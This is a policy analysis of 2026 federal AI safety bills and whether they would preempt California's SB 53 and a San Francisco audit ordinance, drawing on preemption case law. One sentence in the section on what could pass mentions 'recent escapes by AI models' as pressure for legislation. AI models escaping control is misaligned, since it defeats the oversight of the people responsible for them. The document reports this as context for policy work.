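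Three senators were negotiating the federal bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had not published a text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether it would override all state AI laws or only those on catastrophic risk. They also had not settled who would run the safety tests. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, considered the bill the most likely route to a law that year but expected a difficult negotiation.

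Anthropic circulated its own draft privately in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. Under the draft, according to The Next Web, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

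### The change in November

On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan issued a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that turns section 9 into what she calls "floor preemption", Broadband Breakfast reported. State laws more protective than the federal act would survive. Her office said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service.

On the same day, three other House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from frontier developers. It would also create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs, a California Democrat, describing the plan as "a floor – not a ceiling". Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, says it leaves room for Utah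 and other states to set their own safeguards. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, says the sponsors are still taking advice on the bill's text.

Trahan's revised text will need a test for whether a state law is "more protective". If the federal act required an assessment every six months, and California required an audit by a state-chosen auditor before each release, California's audits might be less frequent but harder to manipulate. If courts had to compare the two laws as a whole, each state rule could lead to years of litigation. A clause preserving any additional state duty that a developer can meet while also meeting the federal ones would be much easier to apply.

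#### What could pass, and when

H.R. 9925, like any other pending bill, will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Supporters of a ceiling could still try to attach one to a bill that Congress has to pass in December, such as the defence bill. A similar attempt failed in 2025, and succeeding would be harder now that the Democrat who co-wrote the leading House proposal has abandoned the ceiling.

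Democrats take control of the House of Representatives in January. They will choose its committee chairs and decide which bills reach a House vote, so a federal law that blocks stricter state rules without imposing strong federal duties is very unlikely before 2029. A law that sets minimum duties and lets states go further would still need Trump's signature and 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Trump has wanted a single national standard since at least December 2025, and Democrats are far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

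Compromise is possible because each side has something the other wants. Recent escapes by AI models have also made inaction harder to defend. A temporary bar like the one in the June draft, or a ceiling limited to a few subjects, could return in exchange for compulsory audits. But the most likely outcome for 2027 is that no federal law passes and SB 53 stays in force.

### One audit rule in four situations

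The table compares these proposals by applying each to the same rule. In the example, San Francisco passes its ordinance in 2027 requiring an outside safety audit before the release of a frontier model, and California passes a law with the same wording. SB 53 voids the ordinance whatever Congress does, so the table also shows the result if the Legislature had first repealed section 5(f).

| Federal law | San Francisco's ordinance today | The ordinance if California had repealed section 5(f) | The identical state law |
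|---|---|---|---|
| None | Void under SB 53 | Probably valid | Probably valid |
| A ceiling, as in the July FRONTIER Act | Void under both state and federal law | Void | Void |
| A floor, as in the November proposals | Void under SB 53 | Probably valid if it adds to the federal rule | Valid if it adds to the federal rule |
| A three-year bar, as in the June draft | Void under both state and federal law | Suspended, then probably valid | Suspended, then probably valid |

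The ordinance fails under every version of federal law, so a federal floor would not help San Francisco unless the Legislature also acted. The state law's survival depends on whether federal law sets a floor or a ceiling.

**Under a ceiling**, developers would still face audits. OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly count as very large developers under the July bill, so they would have to hire a licensed verifier. San Francisco's residents would get much of what the ordinance was meant to provide, but through federal law instead of local law. They could not fix a weak federal audit locally, and the federal verifier would report on a schedule, not necessarily before each release as the ordinance requires.

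If the federal act set only a floor, California could keep requiring an audit before release, in addition to the federal assessments. One auditor might do both if the state accepted federal licences. California would gain most by concentrating on what the federal act left out.

If a temporary bar only stopped states from enforcing their laws, California could pass the audit law in 2027 and start the audits on the day the bar ended. If it also stopped states from "adopting" laws, as section 9 of the FRONTIER Act does, California would have to wait until the bar ended to legislate, which could add a year or more. Congress could also extend the bar. Over three years, auditors would lose practice and the models would advance by several generations.

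Federal preemption of SB 53's duties on developers would probably leave its bar on local rules in place. A city might argue from section 5(e) that if federal law displaced SB 53, "this act" would no longer apply, and so neither would the bar. But federal law would displace only the parts of SB 53 that conflict with it. The bar, in section 5(f), imposes no duty on developers, so neither the July bill nor a federal floor would displace it. In any case, a federal ceiling broad enough to displace SB 53's duties would bar the city's ordinance directly.

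### When a federal law saves "State" rules

Trahan and Jacobs both speak of preserving stronger *state* protections. If California repealed section 5(f), San Francisco would need to know whether those protections included a city's rules.

The leading case is *Wisconsin Public Intervenor v. Mortier* (1991). The town of Casey, Wisconsin, required a permit for some uses of pesticide. Ralph Mortier applied to spray his land from the air, but the town let him spray only part of it, and only from the ground. He argued that federal pesticide law preempted the ordinance. That law let "a State" regulate the sale or use of pesticides. Its definition of "State" did not mention towns, and another section referred to states and their political subdivisions separately.

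The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the town. Justice Byron White reasoned that a town is part of the state that creates it, so Congress does not exclude towns merely by giving a power to the states. He required clear evidence that Congress meant to take power from local governments, and did not accept silence as such evidence.

The court went further in *City of Columbus v. Ours Garage* (2002), a dispute over tow trucks. Federal law expressly barred rules made by states and their political subdivisions, but made an exception for the safety authority "of a State". Seven justices held that a state could still pass this authority on to its cities. The other two thought the exception did not cover cities because it left out political subdivisions.

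A federal floor that saved "State" laws would probably save San Francisco's ordinance from *federal* preemption. Congress could remove the doubt by adding "or political subdivision of a State" to the saving clause.

These cases also help cities with purchasing. The July bill preserves rules on buying and using AI "by State governments" and does not mention city governments. San José could argue that its city government is part of the state, but this is harder to argue than the point in the two earlier cases because the phrase describes whose purchases the clause covers, not who may regulate. San José's better argument is that an audit term in its own contract is not regulation.

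But *Mortier* does not help local governments against California itself. Justice White wrote that federal law left the division of power between a state and its towns to the state's "absolute discretion". Wisconsin had let the town of Casey regulate pesticides, but it could have forbidden the town to do so. California bars all local regulation of pesticide use, and it made the same kind of choice in section 5(f).

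### Whether Congress could free cities from section 5(f)

Someone who wanted San Francisco to have its audit might ask Congress to override section 5(f), but the Supreme Court made such an override difficult in *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004).

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 forbids state and local laws that prevent "any entity" from providing telecommunications services. Missouri barred its cities from offering them to the public. A group of cities and their utilities argued that a city was an "entity" and that federal law preempted the state's bar. The Federal Communications Commission sympathized with the cities but rejected their argument, and the Supreme Court ruled against them 8–1.

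Justice David Souter explained that preempting a state's limits on its own cities differs from preempting its limits on private companies. A company freed from a state law can go into business, but a city gets its powers and much of its money from the state, so removing one prohibition may leave it with no authority to act, and the state could respond by cutting its funds. The effects would vary between states for reasons that had nothing to do with telecommunications. The court therefore would not read a federal law as interfering between a state and its cities unless Congress said so unmistakably, and it found the phrase "any entity" too vague.

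A federal floor would fall well short of this test. A clause preserving stronger state and local laws would protect only otherwise valid laws, and it would contain no clear statement that California must let San Francisco regulate.

Even a clear statement might not be enough. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorizing sports betting. Congress can regulate people and companies, and can displace state laws that interfere with that regulation, but it cannot give orders to state legislatures. A federal clause reading "No state may prevent its cities from auditing AI developers" looks like such an order. Its defenders would have to present it as part of the federal regulation of developers, which would be hard if it gave new powers to cities but no rights or duties to any private company.

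Congress has more freedom when it uses funding. In *Lawrence County v. Lead-Deadwood School District* (1985), the Supreme Court let a South Dakota county spend federal payments as it chose, although state law required it to give part of them to schools. Congress could offer California a grant for repealing section 5(f), or pay a city to build a testing laboratory that developers could use voluntarily. None of the published summaries of federal proposals includes either idea. It would be simpler for supporters of local audits to have the California Legislature change section 5(f) by majority vote.

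### The case for one national rule, and the replies

The most common argument for a ceiling is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that also opposed parts of SB 53, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

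The figure is of little use for judging catastrophic risk because it covers every kind of state AI law, including those on hiring, health care and chatbots, most of which the July bill would have left alone. On frontier safety, the sponsors' summary lists only three state statutes. These are broadly similar, and a third transparency report is a small expense for the companies they affect, which spend billions of dollars a year on AI. The cost would rise if ten states each required their own audit before release, but no state has yet required one.

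Supporters of a ceiling have a stronger argument in their second point, that uniform rules can also be better rules. The federal government has classified knowledge of biological and nuclear weapons, laboratories that work on them, and the ability to negotiate with other countries. Fifty states would compete for the small number of people who can evaluate a frontier model. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office made a related claim when it announced the bill, saying that it gives developers "clear rules of the road". Franklin, the Florida Republican among the bill's sponsors, is quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) as saying that the bill concerns only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models.

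This is a good reason to have a strong federal rule but a weaker reason to forbid stronger state rules, because the federal laboratories would be just as useful if California required an extra test. States could also accept a federal licence or incident report instead of demanding their own, as SB 53 already allows for incident reports.

There is also a democratic objection to state rules, because an audit law passed in Sacramento could delay a product in Ohio, whose voters had no say in it. The objection has some force against an audit that blocks a release but very little against a disclosure rule. Federal preemption could create a similar problem. If Congress set a low ceiling on state rules, Californians would face risks from models built a few miles away and could not use their own legislature to reduce them.

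Supporters of a floor worry most that federal rules will prove inadequate. Congress rarely revises a technology law quickly, and a future administration might choose not to enforce this one. The July bill, for example, lets the Commerce Department raise the computing and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so if a cheaper way of training made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law. Until it did, states under a ceiling could not use any of the three barred methods to regulate those models.

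The best argument for a ceiling is that developers may tolerate strict federal audits if they get one set of rules in return, and oppose them if they do not. The July bill supports this argument. It paired the strictest federal duties yet proposed by a bipartisan group with a limited bar on state law, and people who had criticized earlier attempts praised it. If the only alternative were no federal law, frontier developers would face more outside scrutiny under the bill than they do under SB 53, though California would lose its power to add to that scrutiny.

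California is likely to consider compulsory audits in 2027, and these would affect most of the leading American developers whether or not Congress acted. The July bill would be a poor substitute for those audits if the federal verifiers turned out to be lenient. A federal bar on state rules that took effect only when federal audits began, and expired unless Congress renewed it, would give developers uniform rules while the new system was being tested. If the system failed, Congress could let the bar expire and states would recover their powers.
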